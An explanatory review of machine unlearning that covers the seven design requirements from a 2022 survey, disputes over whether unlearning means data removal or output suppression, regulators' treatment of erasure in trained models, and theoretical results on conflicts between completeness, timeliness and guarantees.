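# Common design requirements for machine unlearning methods

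## What are the seven requirements, and what did the 2022 survey find missing?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine learning model so that chosen training data no longer influences it. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and statutes in California and Canada give people some right to have a company erase their personal data, and a company that trained a model on that data has to work out what erasure means for the model. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), which gave the field its name, also considered uses beyond privacy, such as correcting attack detectors that an attacker has fed crafted examples and recommendation engines with mistaken entries in their data.

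A database stores each record separately, so deleting a record removes it. Removing a record's influence from a trained model is harder because training repeatedly adjusts one shared set of numbers, the model's parameters. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, attribute much of the difficulty to the fact that once a record has changed the parameters, every later update depends on that change, and nobody has an efficient way to compute what the parameters would have been without it. Training is also random. Two runs on the same data usually end with different parameters, so comparing the parameters of two models does not reveal which data went into them. The data can still leave a detectable trace in a model's behaviour. In a membership inference test, someone queries a model and tries to tell from its responses whether a particular item was in its training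 data.

The standard way to unlearn a record is to delete it and retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data. The record cannot influence the retrained model, because the training run never used it. Most researchers therefore judge unlearning methods against this model, though some dispute the choice. The drawback is that each deletion request requires a full training run.

Some notation helps here. Call the full training set $D$. The forget set $D_f$ is the part to remove, and the retain set is the rest, $D \setminus D_f$. A learning algorithm $A$ turns data into a model, and an unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the data, the forget set and the trained model and returns a new model. Because training is random, each procedure has a distribution of possible results. Unlearning is exact when $U$ produces the same distribution of models as retraining on the retain set. It is approximate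 when the two distributions are only close, within a stated tolerance. The usual form of the tolerance, for a single deleted record $z$ and any set $T$ of possible models, is a bound on a ratio:

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{\Pr(U(D,z,A(D)) \in T)}{\Pr(A(D \setminus z) \in T)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

With ε = 0, the ratio must be 1, which is exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1, it can be between about 0.90 and 1.11, so if retraining would produce an outcome 10% of the time, unlearning must produce it roughly 9% to 11% of the time. A looser version adds a small allowance, δ, for cases where the ratio bound fails.

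*A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) contains both these definitions and the list of requirements. Its restatement of the bound mistakenly uses the logarithm of a difference instead of a difference of logarithms. Nguyen and colleagues posted the manuscript online in September 2022, last revised it there in September 2024, and published the journal version in 2025 as article 108 in volume 16, issue 5 of *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology*.

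### The seven requirements

*Completeness* requires the unlearned model to match the retrained one. Nguyen and colleagues take the requirement from Cao and Yang but define it slightly differently. In the book chapter *Machine Unlearning*, Cao calls a removal complete when it reverses all the effects of a data sample on both the model and the feature set (the properties of the data that the model works with). Nguyen and colleagues compare outputs instead, requiring the two models to make the same predictions, including the same errors. They propose to measure this as the percentage of test items on which the two models agree. This requires training the comparison model first, and a provider who can easily do that has little need of unlearning. One substitute they list is relearning time. If a few steps of further training restore the model's performance on the forgotten data, some of the information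 was probably still there.

*Timeliness*, which also comes from Cao and Yang, is the time that unlearning saves, measured as the speed-up over retraining from the moment a deletion request arrives. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off with completeness, since a shortcut that avoids retraining may leave some trace of the data behind. They think retraining may be the better choice for a very large forget set, because a long run of unlearning steps can badly degrade the model even when each step has a bounded error. An average speed-up can also hide bad cases. The survey discusses work by Marchant and colleagues on an attacker who plants training data chosen to make its later removal as slow as possible.

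The *accuracy*, or utility, requirement is that the model must still be useful after unlearning. Ideally the provider would compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, but often there isn't one, so people test on fresh data or compare with the original model. Nguyen and colleagues name no founding paper for this requirement, but in their discussion of metrics they split it into three conditions: accuracy on the forget set should resemble the retrained model's, accuracy on the retain set should stay close to the original model's, and accuracy on separate test data should be comparable to the retrained model's. A retrained model will often classify a forgotten photograph of a cat correctly because it learned about cats from other photographs, so an unlearned model that gets every forgotten item wrong fails the forget-set condition.

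*Lightweight cost* means keeping storage low, along with any computing beyond the unlearning step itself. Some methods are fast only because the provider prepared for them by saving checkpoints (copies of the model part-way through training), logs of past updates, or the training data. The survey draws on Bourtoule and colleagues, whose SISA method divides the data among several smaller models, retrains only the one affected by a deletion, and uses stored checkpoints to shorten that retraining. The survey gives no formula for lightweight cost, and none of the twelve evaluation metrics it lists measures storage.

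A *provable guarantee* is a mathematical bound on how far the unlearned model can differ from the retrained one, such as the ratio above, and the natural figure to report is ε. The survey cites Guo and colleagues, who developed certified removal (unlearning with such a bound), and Neel and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues caution that these guarantees assume models with similar parameters perform similarly. The ratio bound, as they state it, also covers only one deleted record, and they leave open whether a constant bound can hold for larger forget sets. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the model, doesn't meet their stricter standard because each record's contribution is small but not zero. They add that the model could not learn at all if every record's contribution were zero.

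The survey again cites Bourtoule and colleagues for *model-agnosticism*, the requirement that one unlearning procedure work across different kinds of model and learning algorithm, preferably with its guarantee intact. This requirement also has no proposed measure. A list of models on which the procedure works would be the obvious evidence, but there is no standard for how long that list should be.

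The seventh requirement is *verifiability*, without which users would have to take the provider's word for the removal even if a method met the other six. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines it as the provider being able to prove the removal, or users being able to test for it themselves. The need for it depends on how much one trusts the provider. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest provider, while *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) starts from the view that the honesty of companies offering unlearning is often questionable. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a check from earlier work that uses backdoors. A user plants a hidden trigger in the training data that makes the model misclassify anything carrying it, then tests whether the trigger still works after the deletion. Nguyen and colleagues concede that this may be too intrusive for a trustworthy system and that it can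 give false results.

### A spam filter that unlearns by subtraction

Cao and Yang's own method shows how many of the requirements a simple model can satisfy. They rewrite a learning algorithm as sums over the training data, then unlearn an item by updating the few sums it contributed to. This works for any algorithm that learns only from statistics about the data, an approach known as statistical query learning. According to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*, they tested it on four real systems: a recommendation system, two malware detectors and a spam filter.

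The arithmetic is easy to see in a naive Bayes spam filter, which classifies an email using the share of past spam emails that contained each of its words. Suppose "refund" occurred in 40 of 100 spam emails, a share of 0.400, and somebody asks the provider to delete one of those 40. The provider subtracts one from both counts, leaving 39 of 99, or about 0.394. Retraining on the remaining emails would give the same counts. The provider does the same for every other word in the deleted email and for the overall totals. An email with 150 distinct words takes a little over 150 subtractions, whether the filter was trained on a hundred emails or a hundred million.

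The table shows how well this filter meets each of the seven requirements. The last column shows the mark Nguyen and colleagues give statistical query learning as a whole.

| Requirement | The spam filter | Mark for the whole family |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Met: 39 of 99, as after retraining | Full |
| Timeliness | Met: the work depends on the length of one email | Full |
| Accuracy | Met: identical to the retrained filter | Partial |
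| Lightweight cost | Met: one stored count per word and class | Full |
| Provable guarantee | Met: ε = 0, by arithmetic | Partial |
| Model-agnosticism | Not met | No column |
| Verifiability | Not met | Partial |

Completeness, accuracy and the guarantee all follow here from the subtraction reproducing the retrained model. The family's lower marks probably reflect members such as k-means clustering and gradient descent, in which each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. Removing an item then leaves the model slightly away from its settled state, and it needs a few more rounds of learning.

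Subtraction is not model-agnostic because it needs a model built out of sums. Nguyen and colleagues still list statistical query learning as "model-agnostic" because the idea covers many algorithms, but they accept that it does not scale to deep neural networks, where the number of queries could grow exponentially. Bourtoule and colleagues write that no efficient algorithms of this kind exist for such models.

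Verifiability fails for a different reason. The person who asked for the deletion sees only which emails the filter blocks. If the provider did nothing, the filter would still use 0.400 instead of 0.394, and it would sort almost every email the same way. The survey's measure of completeness would also miss this, because the untouched filter would agree with the retrained one on nearly all test emails and score close to 100% without having unlearned anything. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* contains a similar objection to checks based on accuracy, which is that removing some samples may barely change how well the model does on them.

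### The open question

Nguyen and colleagues list "Unified Design Requirements" first among their open research questions. They find "no absolute winner that satisfies all design requirements" among existing approaches, and they ask for a method that meets every requirement. They also ask for coverage of other situations that real systems face, because most unlearning algorithms do approximate unlearning of individual data items.

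Three of the neglected situations limit which data the provider can still use. In zero-glance unlearning, the provider may not use the forget set once the request has arrived, and works from the retain set or a sample of it. This is already a problem for the spam filter, because subtraction needs the words of the deleted email. In few-shot unlearning, the provider has only a small part of the forget set. Zero-shot unlearning is supposed to work without access to the training data, but the survey is inconsistent about this. Its general formula still includes the forget set, while the method it then describes has only the names of the classes to forget.

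The other gaps concern what people ask to have removed. A feature request covers one attribute across many records, such as everyone's postcode. A class request covers everything under one label, such as all the images of one person in a face recognition system. A task request covers one of several tasks that a model has learned in turn. Stream requests arrive one after another, and they are harder to handle when the choice of what to delete next depends on the model that the last deletion produced.

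The survey's comparison table has columns for six of the seven requirements. The seventh, model-agnosticism, is instead one of the survey's three categories of methods, alongside "model-intrinsic" and "data-driven". In the manuscript's table of thirteen families of methods, no family has full marks in all six columns. Differential privacy, certified removal and the methods for linear models have the most, with full marks in four columns each. Only three families have full marks for verifiability, the fewest in any column.

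Eleven of the thirteen families fully support removing single items, but only two fully support class requests and two support streams. None fully supports feature or task requests. In the restricted settings, three families fully support zero-glance unlearning, one fully supports zero-shot, and one fully supports few-shot.

I would not lean hard on any single mark, is what a careful reader ought to conclude from some of the entries.

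The table's legend distinguishes full, partial and no support but gives no thresholds, such as how large a speed-up or how small an ε is required, so two experts could fill in the table differently. The table lists data partitioning, which includes SISA, as having no support for timeliness, yet Bourtoule and colleagues measured unlearning 4.63 times faster than retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers. It also lists methods for linear models as having full support for exact unlearning and none for approximate unlearning, but the survey's text describes one of the main examples as an approximate method.

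## Do researchers and regulators mean the same thing by unlearning?

Four of the seven requirements (completeness, timeliness, accuracy and the provable guarantee) depend at least partly on a comparison with the retrained model, so researchers who disagree about whether that is the right comparison also disagree about most of the list. They had no reason to disagree about the spam filter, because the request named one specific email. That changed with large language models, because people now also ask developers to remove things that aren't records, such as all of a model's information about a novelist or its ability to help someone build a weapon.

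### The case for a narrow meaning

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would keep it for cases with a precisely specified forget set, where the aim is a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that set. They accept comparisons of parameters or behaviour, and consider the ε and δ bound one reasonable measure among several. But they require the comparison to be with the retrained model, or with a stand-in that the researcher names and justifies.

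Many requests don't fit this definition. "Forget Stephen King" could cover the facts of King's life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. A request to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Yoon and colleagues are less concerned with this vagueness than with the need for someone to decide what the model should and shouldn't do, a policy choice that the training data cannot settle.

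Yoon and colleagues sort the other common uses of the word "unlearning" into five overlapping groups. Suppression lowers the probability that the model produces chosen outputs, for example by gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Obfuscation distorts the model's internal activity so that it becomes incoherent or uninformative on a topic. Knowledge editing replaces one answer with another. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know". Inference-time interventions, such as input and output filters, leave the parameters unchanged. They think all five can be useful, but none generally yields a model that matches one retrained without the forget set.

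The same split runs through the benchmarks that researchers use to compare methods. The table follows Yoon and colleagues' account of four leading ones.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Compared with a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | The model favours right answers over wrong ones to the same degree as the retrained model | Yes |
| MUSE | Six criteria, including little recall of the forgotten text or its facts, and no privacy leakage | For privacy leakage, but not for recall |
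| RWKU | Real-world knowledge stays hidden under direct questions, fill-in-the-blank tests, membership inference and adversarial prompts | No |
| WMDP | Lower accuracy on questions about biological, chemical and cyber security hazards | No |

TOFU comes closest to the narrow definition. For each question, it computes a ratio between the probabilities a model gives to the correct answer and to some incorrect ones. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the unlearned and retrained models produce similar sets of ratios. But Yoon and colleagues found later papers that used TOFU without the retrained model and counted a method as successful if the model stopped giving the original answers.

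A model that refuses every question does very well on that kind of test. MUSE measures recall with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a reference answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. Suppose the forget set is a hundred news articles, and the original model scores 0.80 on questions about them. A model retrained without the articles scores 0.25, because its training data includes other coverage of the same events and it can guess some of the rest. A model that always refuses scores about 0. If lower is better, the refusing model beats the retrained model, which is supposed to define success. If the aim is to match the retrained model, a score of 0.27 is much better than 0.

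Benchmark designers also test the model on material it should have kept, to guard against this. These tests catch a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses only questions about the hundred articles. Selective refusal can also reveal what the model was meant to forget. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) describes a "Streisand effect", in which forgetting an item too thoroughly reveals that it was in the training data.

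Refusal also leaves intact any general skill the model gained from the data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's step-by-step mathematical solutions without permission, and then has to unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in that collection and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. On the narrow definition, the developer has succeeded only if the model loses whatever skill a model retrained without the solutions would lack. Yoon and colleagues accept that this loss may be unwelcome, since developers usually want to keep the skill. They recommend testing the model on new problems of the same kind and comparing its results with the retrained model's.

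### When nobody can list the forget set

The opposing case is strongest for dangerous knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, points out that a model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from ordinary school chemistry. A developer could delete every document about poisons and retrain, and the new model might still be able to help a poisoner. Deleting all the chemistry would prevent that, but the model would then know no chemistry. Between these two options, the developer has no obvious way to decide which documents belong in the forget set. The developer wants to know what the model can do, and showing that it matches a retrained model doesn't answer that.

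Bogen and colleagues give a real example from copyright, the image generator CommonCanvas, whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. When asked for "Mickey Mouse", the model produces images that a court could find substantially similar to the character. CommonCanvas is in effect a model retrained without the copyrighted pictures, yet a copyright holder would have little reason to be satisfied with it.

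Some researchers use "unlearning" more broadly. For Marino and colleagues, unlearning can target concepts and behaviours, even those with no direct connection to particular training items. They count any method that changes the model's parameters as unlearning, but not output filters. Liu's *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an introductory essay on Stanford's AI laboratory blog, lists both user privacy and removing harmfulness as goals of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues quote the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which said that unlearning can help remove capabilities useful for making explosives or biological weapons.

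Bogen and colleagues' working definition of unlearning covers both *removal*, which takes the effect of training data out of a model, and *suppression*, which keeps certain content out of its outputs. But they also write that suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and looks more like alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Removal applies to items that someone can find in the training data, while suppression usually concerns what the model has generalised from many items at once. Success at one doesn't bring success at the other. A model retrained without somebody's phone number can still generate that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A user can also put the deleted information into a prompt, and the model can then reason with it.

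Suppression can require a company to keep what it is supposed to remove. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, and a filter that hides someone's address may need a copy of the address that the person asked the company to delete. Still, Bogen and colleagues think suppression is often what the interested parties really care about, and suggest that researchers who want to influence policy give it more attention.

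Yoon and colleagues don't object to any of these aims. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that each had its own guarantee and standard of comparison. This looks like the most workable compromise, because a model can achieve one aim and fail at the other. CommonCanvas succeeds at data unlearning but fails at behaviour unlearning, and the reverse is true of a model that reliably refuses to discuss its forget set. But the compromise makes it harder to set common requirements. Without a forget set, there is no retrained model to compare against, so completeness and the provable guarantee, as Nguyen and colleagues define them, don't apply. Developers have to choose an acceptable level of ability instead, and their choices will differ.

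### An objection to retraining itself

Even when the forget set is clear, matching the retrained model may be the wrong goal. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that matching it can expose people who never asked for a deletion.

Cohen and colleagues' simplest example is a published median. Five people contribute the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, one each, and the provider publishes the median, 3. The owner of the 5 then asks for its deletion, which leaves 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the example, the median of an even-length list is the lower of the two middle values, so the provider now publishes 2. That number belongs to someone who requested nothing, and the owner of the 5, who could not have learned it from the first release, has learned it by deleting their own data. The provider has still met the retraining standard exactly, with ε = 0.

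Publishing a median gives away one person's number from the start, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns a task that a provider can perform once with differential privacy, so the result reveals little about any individual. Informally, they show that if the provider redoes this task from scratch after each deletion, an attacker who owns a very small number of the records can delete them one at a time and reconstruct almost all of the others. "Very small" here means any number that grows with the size of the dataset, however slowly.

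The proof uses a dataset that mixes real records with blank ones belonging to the attacker. The provider has a fixed list of counting questions about the real records, divided into batches, and must give approximate answers to the batch determined by the number of blank records. One batch of noisy answers is harmless, but the provider has to answer the next batch whenever the attacker deletes enough blanks. Dwork and Yekhanin had earlier shown that reasonably accurate answers to the whole list are enough to recover nearly every real record.

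Nobody would set such a task in practice, and the theorem's privacy guarantee is weaker than the usual kind. With stricter settings, the attacker needs to own more records. Cohen and colleagues also tested a more ordinary program, which sorts numbers into two clusters and publishes the average of each. Deleting a high number lowers the upper cluster's average, which can move a borderline number from the lower cluster into the upper one. When exactly one number moves, the attacker can calculate it from the old and new averages. In their simulations, this happened several times in a run of deletions.

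Their alternative is a definition they call "undeleted-safe". Write $A(D)$ for the provider's first output and $A(D, y_1)$ for the output after the deletion of $y_1$. In its simplest version, the definition requires a procedure, Sim, that can imitate the whole series of outputs from the first one and the deleted values alone:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(A(D), y_1, \dots, y_k) \approx \big(A(D),\ A(D,y_1),\ \dots,\ A(D,y_1,\dots,y_k)\big)$$

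If such a procedure exists, an attacker learns nothing new from the later outputs about the people who stayed. A published sum meets this definition. The five numbers add up to 15, so anyone who knows that the provider deleted a 5 can work out that the next sum is 10. A published median doesn't meet it, because a first median of 3 and a deleted 5 don't determine the next median. If the list had been 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the first median would still have been 3, but the second would have been 1. Cao and Yang's method of unlearning by subtraction fits the definition well, because each update depends only on the old sums and the deleted item.

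The definition does not require the provider to forget anything. Cohen and colleagues point out that a provider could publish the exact median once, ignore every later deletion request, and still satisfy the definition. It also does not protect the person who leaves, since anyone who sees the sum fall from 15 to 10 knows that person's number was 5. Cohen and colleagues respond that people may accept that risk when they ask for a deletion. So the definition cannot replace completeness. It could be an additional requirement, but a provider of exact medians could not meet both, because it would have to publish the 2 to match the retrained result and withhold it to protect the person it belongs to.

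### What regulators ask for

The law has no single position on whether unlearning means removal or suppression. Bogen and colleagues describe a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to keep certain links out of search results in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. The US Federal Trade Commission went much further in its 2021 order against Everalbum, which had built facial recognition models with photos it kept unlawfully. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 article in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, note that the order made Everalbum delete the models as well as the data.

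Hutson and colleagues find no definitive guidance from data protection authorities on how complete the forgetting has to be in a trained model. They think a regulator might accept a reasonable effort with the best available methods, but would probably not accept a model that could still output someone's exact home address. They conclude that only exact methods or ones with a certified bound are defensible under a literal reading of the right to erasure. That is a problem for companies that run large language models, because according to Bogen and colleagues, exact methods that avoid full retraining usually need a special training process from the start, so a company can't add them to a model it has already trained.

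Proving erasure and meeting legal deadlines are harder still. Hutson and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed test for whether a model has completely forgotten an item, and that current techniques can't always produce evidence an outsider could check. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company must erase data "without undue delay" and normally tell the person within a month what it has done. Some scholars have suggested collecting requests and updating the model every few months, but it isn't clear that regulators would allow this. If a company has used the model to train smaller ones, unlearning in the original doesn't change them.

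Marino and colleagues look at the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act rather than the right to erasure. They identify six ways unlearning might help a company comply, each with its own measure of success.

| Purpose | How to judge success | A main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy | The model's accuracy | Finding the faulty data |
| Less bias | Differences between groups, or tests for biased outputs | Unlearning can't supply missing data |
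| Resisting attacks that extract confidential data | Whether the attacks still work | New kinds of attack usually succeed |
| Undoing data poisoning | Whether the planted effect has gone | Current methods mostly fail |
| Curbing other harmful outputs | Tests of the particular behaviour | Defining a forget set for a concept |
| Copyright compliance | How readily the model produces similar works | Other data can lead to the same likeness |

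None of these measures compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. When the goal is accuracy, Marino and colleagues say the company shouldn't need a privacy guarantee for the unlearned data. For confidential data, they consider training with differential privacy safer where it is practical. They assume that a company that trained on works whose owners had opted out can't cure the violation by unlearning, because it happened during training. They ask lawmakers to clarify that point and to endorse unlearning explicitly as a way to comply.

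European regulators have so far said little that would settle this question. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the national authorities that enforce the data protection regulation. For its report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organisations about how they handle erasure requests. None of the seven recurring problems identified in the report is about trained models. The closest are difficulty deleting data from back-ups and the use of weak anonymisation instead of deletion.

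The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) directly address model training. The board adopted them as a draft on 7 July 2026, with comments due by 30 October. According to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the draft acknowledges that what a model has learned cannot easily be unlearned today. A law firm's summary, Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, mentions unlearning in connection with sensitive data such as health records, alongside filtering before collection, quick deletion and continuous monitoring of outputs. Commentary from another firm, Baker McKenzie, lists stronger output filters and restrictions on prompts. If these accounts are right, the board is considering removal and suppression as parts of one set of safeguards.

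There appears to be no formal technical standard for unlearning either. The closest candidate is a draft specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, but it covers de-identifying training data, which happens before a model is trained.

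## Which requirements can be proved to conflict?

Retraining from scratch on the retain set meets four of the seven requirements at once. It satisfies completeness and accuracy because it produces the very model that unlearned models are compared against, its guarantee holds with ε = 0, and it works for any learning algorithm. So these four requirements, as Nguyen and colleagues define them, cannot be proved to conflict with one another. Conflicts appear only when the provider has limited time, storage or access to data, or when "forgetting" means something other than matching the retrained model.

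### Guarantees for every kind of model

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) showed how to guarantee unlearning without retraining after every request. Its method, certified removal, works for linear models such as logistic regression.

The provider prepares for deletions during training by adding a random term to the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. This moves the trained model slightly away from the best fit, by an amount that outsiders don't know. When a deletion request arrives, the provider takes a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where the new minimum lies:

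$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the current parameters, $\Delta$ is the slope of the deleted record's share of the loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, or curvature, of the loss on the remaining data.

Suppose a model consists of one number, chosen to minimise the sum of squared distances to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its value is the mean, 3. To delete the 5, the provider computes the slope of $(w-5)^2$ at 3, which is −4, and the curvature of the other four terms, which is 8. The new value is 3 − 4/8 = 2.5, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The step is exact for squared error because the curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression the curvature changes with the parameters, so the step only approximates the retrained solution.

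Even a small error in unlearning can reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a regression in which each record affects only its own weight, so any weight above zero shows that its record was used. The random term $b$ in the loss hides such errors. If the loss still has a slope $u$ after the unlearning step, the new parameters are exactly those that retraining would have produced with the random term $b-u$ instead of $b$. When the noise is much larger than $u$, the two terms are almost equally likely, and an observer can't tell unlearning from retraining. The possible error grows with each deletion, so the provider adds up the error bounds and retrains once the total exceeds a budget.

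Adding more noise allows more removals before retraining but makes the model less accurate. On a set of a million photographs of scenes, Guo and colleagues could remove over 10,000 photographs before retraining if they let accuracy fall from 88.6% to 83.3%. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training.

The proof needs a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so that each value of the random term leads to exactly one trained model. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, so a point with no slope may be in a different valley from the retrained model. Where the surface curves downwards, a Newton step can move towards a peak. The size of the Hessian is also a problem, since it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Guo and colleagues partly solve these problems by unlearning only from a final linear layer, on top of a network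 trained on public data or with differential privacy.

Later researchers have extended guarantees to deep networks. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how Zhang and colleagues add a constant to the Hessian, which makes the loss surface behave locally like a bowl. The method in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) keeps training on the retained data while adding noise. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), many of these guarantees assume that the loss is smooth or that it curves upwards in every direction, and modern networks may violate both assumptions. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, limiting the curvature only in the region that training and unlearning pass through.

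A guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) compares certified values of ε with the smallest values consistent with what an auditor can detect. With one method for non-convex models, the audited value was about zero even when the certified ε was 100,000. That ε allows the ratio between the two probabilities to reach $e^{100{,}000}$, so the guarantee rules out nothing in practice. The method may forget well, but its certificate is no evidence that it does. The gap between certified and audited values was much smaller for a simple convex problem.

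*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that a single Newton step is not enough, even for convex models, when there are many parameters relative to the amount of data. In their review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), Maleki, Sen and colleagues write that most unlearning theory covers convex problems with few dimensions, and that the fundamental limits are "largely unknown".

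Researchers lack good proofs that unlearning works for deep networks, but they haven't proved that offering guarantees conflicts with working on any type of model. Bourtoule and colleagues' SISA method gives exact unlearning for deep networks if the developer uses it from the start of training.

### How much time unlearning can save

There is a proved conflict between completeness and timeliness, though only for some methods. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Forget?*, define the "unlearning complexity ratio" as the time needed to unlearn divided by the time needed to retrain:

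$$\frac{T_{\text{unlearn}}(e)}{T_{\text{retrain}}(e)}$$

Unlearning time and retraining time are both counted in gradient steps, each of which adjusts the parameters using one retained record. The allowed error, $e$, is how much worse the resulting model may perform on the retained data than the best possible model. Each time is the number of steps the best algorithm needs on the hardest problem in a broad class. A ratio of 0.1 means that unlearning takes a tenth as long as retraining.

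The ratio depends on the fraction of data to forget, $r$, the number of parameters, $d$, and the strictness of the guarantee, $s=\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\epsilon$. Let $e_0$ be an error so large that an untrained model would be good enough. The last column gives the thresholds for $d=10$, $r=0.01$ and $s=1$, with the unknown constants set to 1.

| Allowed error | What is possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
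| Above $\frac{r}{1-r}\left(\frac{r}{1-r}+s\sqrt{d}\right)e_0$ | Adding noise to the parameters is enough, so the ratio is 0 | Above 3.2% of $e_0$ |
| Well above $\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^2(1+ds^2)\,e_0$ | Adding noise and then training on retained data beats retraining | Above 0.11% of $e_0$ |
| Below a constant times $\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^2(1+s^2)\,e_0$ | The ratio can't fall below a fixed positive number | Below 0.02% of $e_0$ |

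The theorems leave a gap for errors between 0.02% and 0.11%, because only the upper bound grows with the number of parameters. In the lowest range, unlearning might still save a fixed share of the time, such as half, but even a tiny deletion would take a substantial fraction of the time of a full training run. Exact unlearning corresponds to an infinite $s$, so every useful level of error falls in that range.

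Accuracy is part of this conflict too, since a provider that tolerates a worse model can unlearn almost for free.

The proof uses pairs of problems that have the same solution on the full data but very different solutions on the retained data, so starting from the original model doesn't help distinguish them. The unlearning method has to sample retained records to do that, which takes about as long as retraining.

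This argument holds only if the method can't access the forget set, a restriction Nguyen and colleagues call zero-glance. Van Waerebeke and colleagues also assume a strongly convex loss and methods that use only gradients. The limit doesn't apply to the spam filter because its provider still has the deleted email.

The barrier disappears, at least for convex problems, when the method can use the forget set. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, start from the fact that the original model minimises the loss on all the data. At that point, the pull of the retained records on the parameters exactly cancels the pull of the forgotten ones:

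$$(1-r)\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}} = -r\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

With 1,000 records to forget and 99,000 to keep, the provider can learn the average gradient of the 99,000 by examining only the 1,000. For a small enough forget set, the resulting method beats retraining at any allowed error. In a test on handwritten digits where 0.1% of the data had to be forgotten, its error was nearly 100 times lower than that of rival methods with the same computing budget. The new proof still requires strong convexity and adds an assumption of smoothness.

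### Methods that use only the forget set

Developers of large language models often have the opposite problem. They have the forget set, but the retain set is so large that revisiting even a small part of it is expensive. Many therefore use local unlearning, which relies only on gradients computed on the forget set. The simplest version is gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set.

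Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that local methods can't reliably match the retrained model when developers train in stages, as they do with language models. Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can pin down. One model learns dataset A and then dataset B, and another learns B and then A. A penalty in each stage keeps the parameters close to their previous values, so the two models end up in different places. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. The difference between their parameters after $t$ steps is

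$$\Delta_t = (I+M)^t\,\Delta_0$$

where $M$ depends on the forget set and the step size. Each step stretches the original difference in the directions that the forget set occupies. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the models' predictions is at least

$$C(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

for positive constants $C$ and $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the factor $(1+\rho)^{2t}$ reaches about 45 after 20 steps. In a model with one parameter, values of 1.0 and 1.2 would move from 0.2 apart to about 1.35 apart. The two models can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

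This bound describes what happens after many steps of gradient ascent, which developers avoid because so many steps ruin the model. Yu and colleagues therefore tested shorter runs on five Llama and Qwen language models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They trained four versions of each model on four datasets, one after another, covering instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and the other datasets stayed in the same order. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler local algorithms, NPO and SimNPO.

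The forget score measures how far the average log probability of a refusal fell. For the smallest Llama model under gradient ascent, the scores were 7.893, 5.341, 6.346 and 0.178, ordered from when the model learned the refusals first to when it learned them last. The highest score means the probability became about 2,700 times smaller, and the lowest means it became about 1.2 times smaller. Yu and colleagues write that forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last in all but one combination of model and algorithm, but their table shows two exceptions out of fifteen. For the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order.

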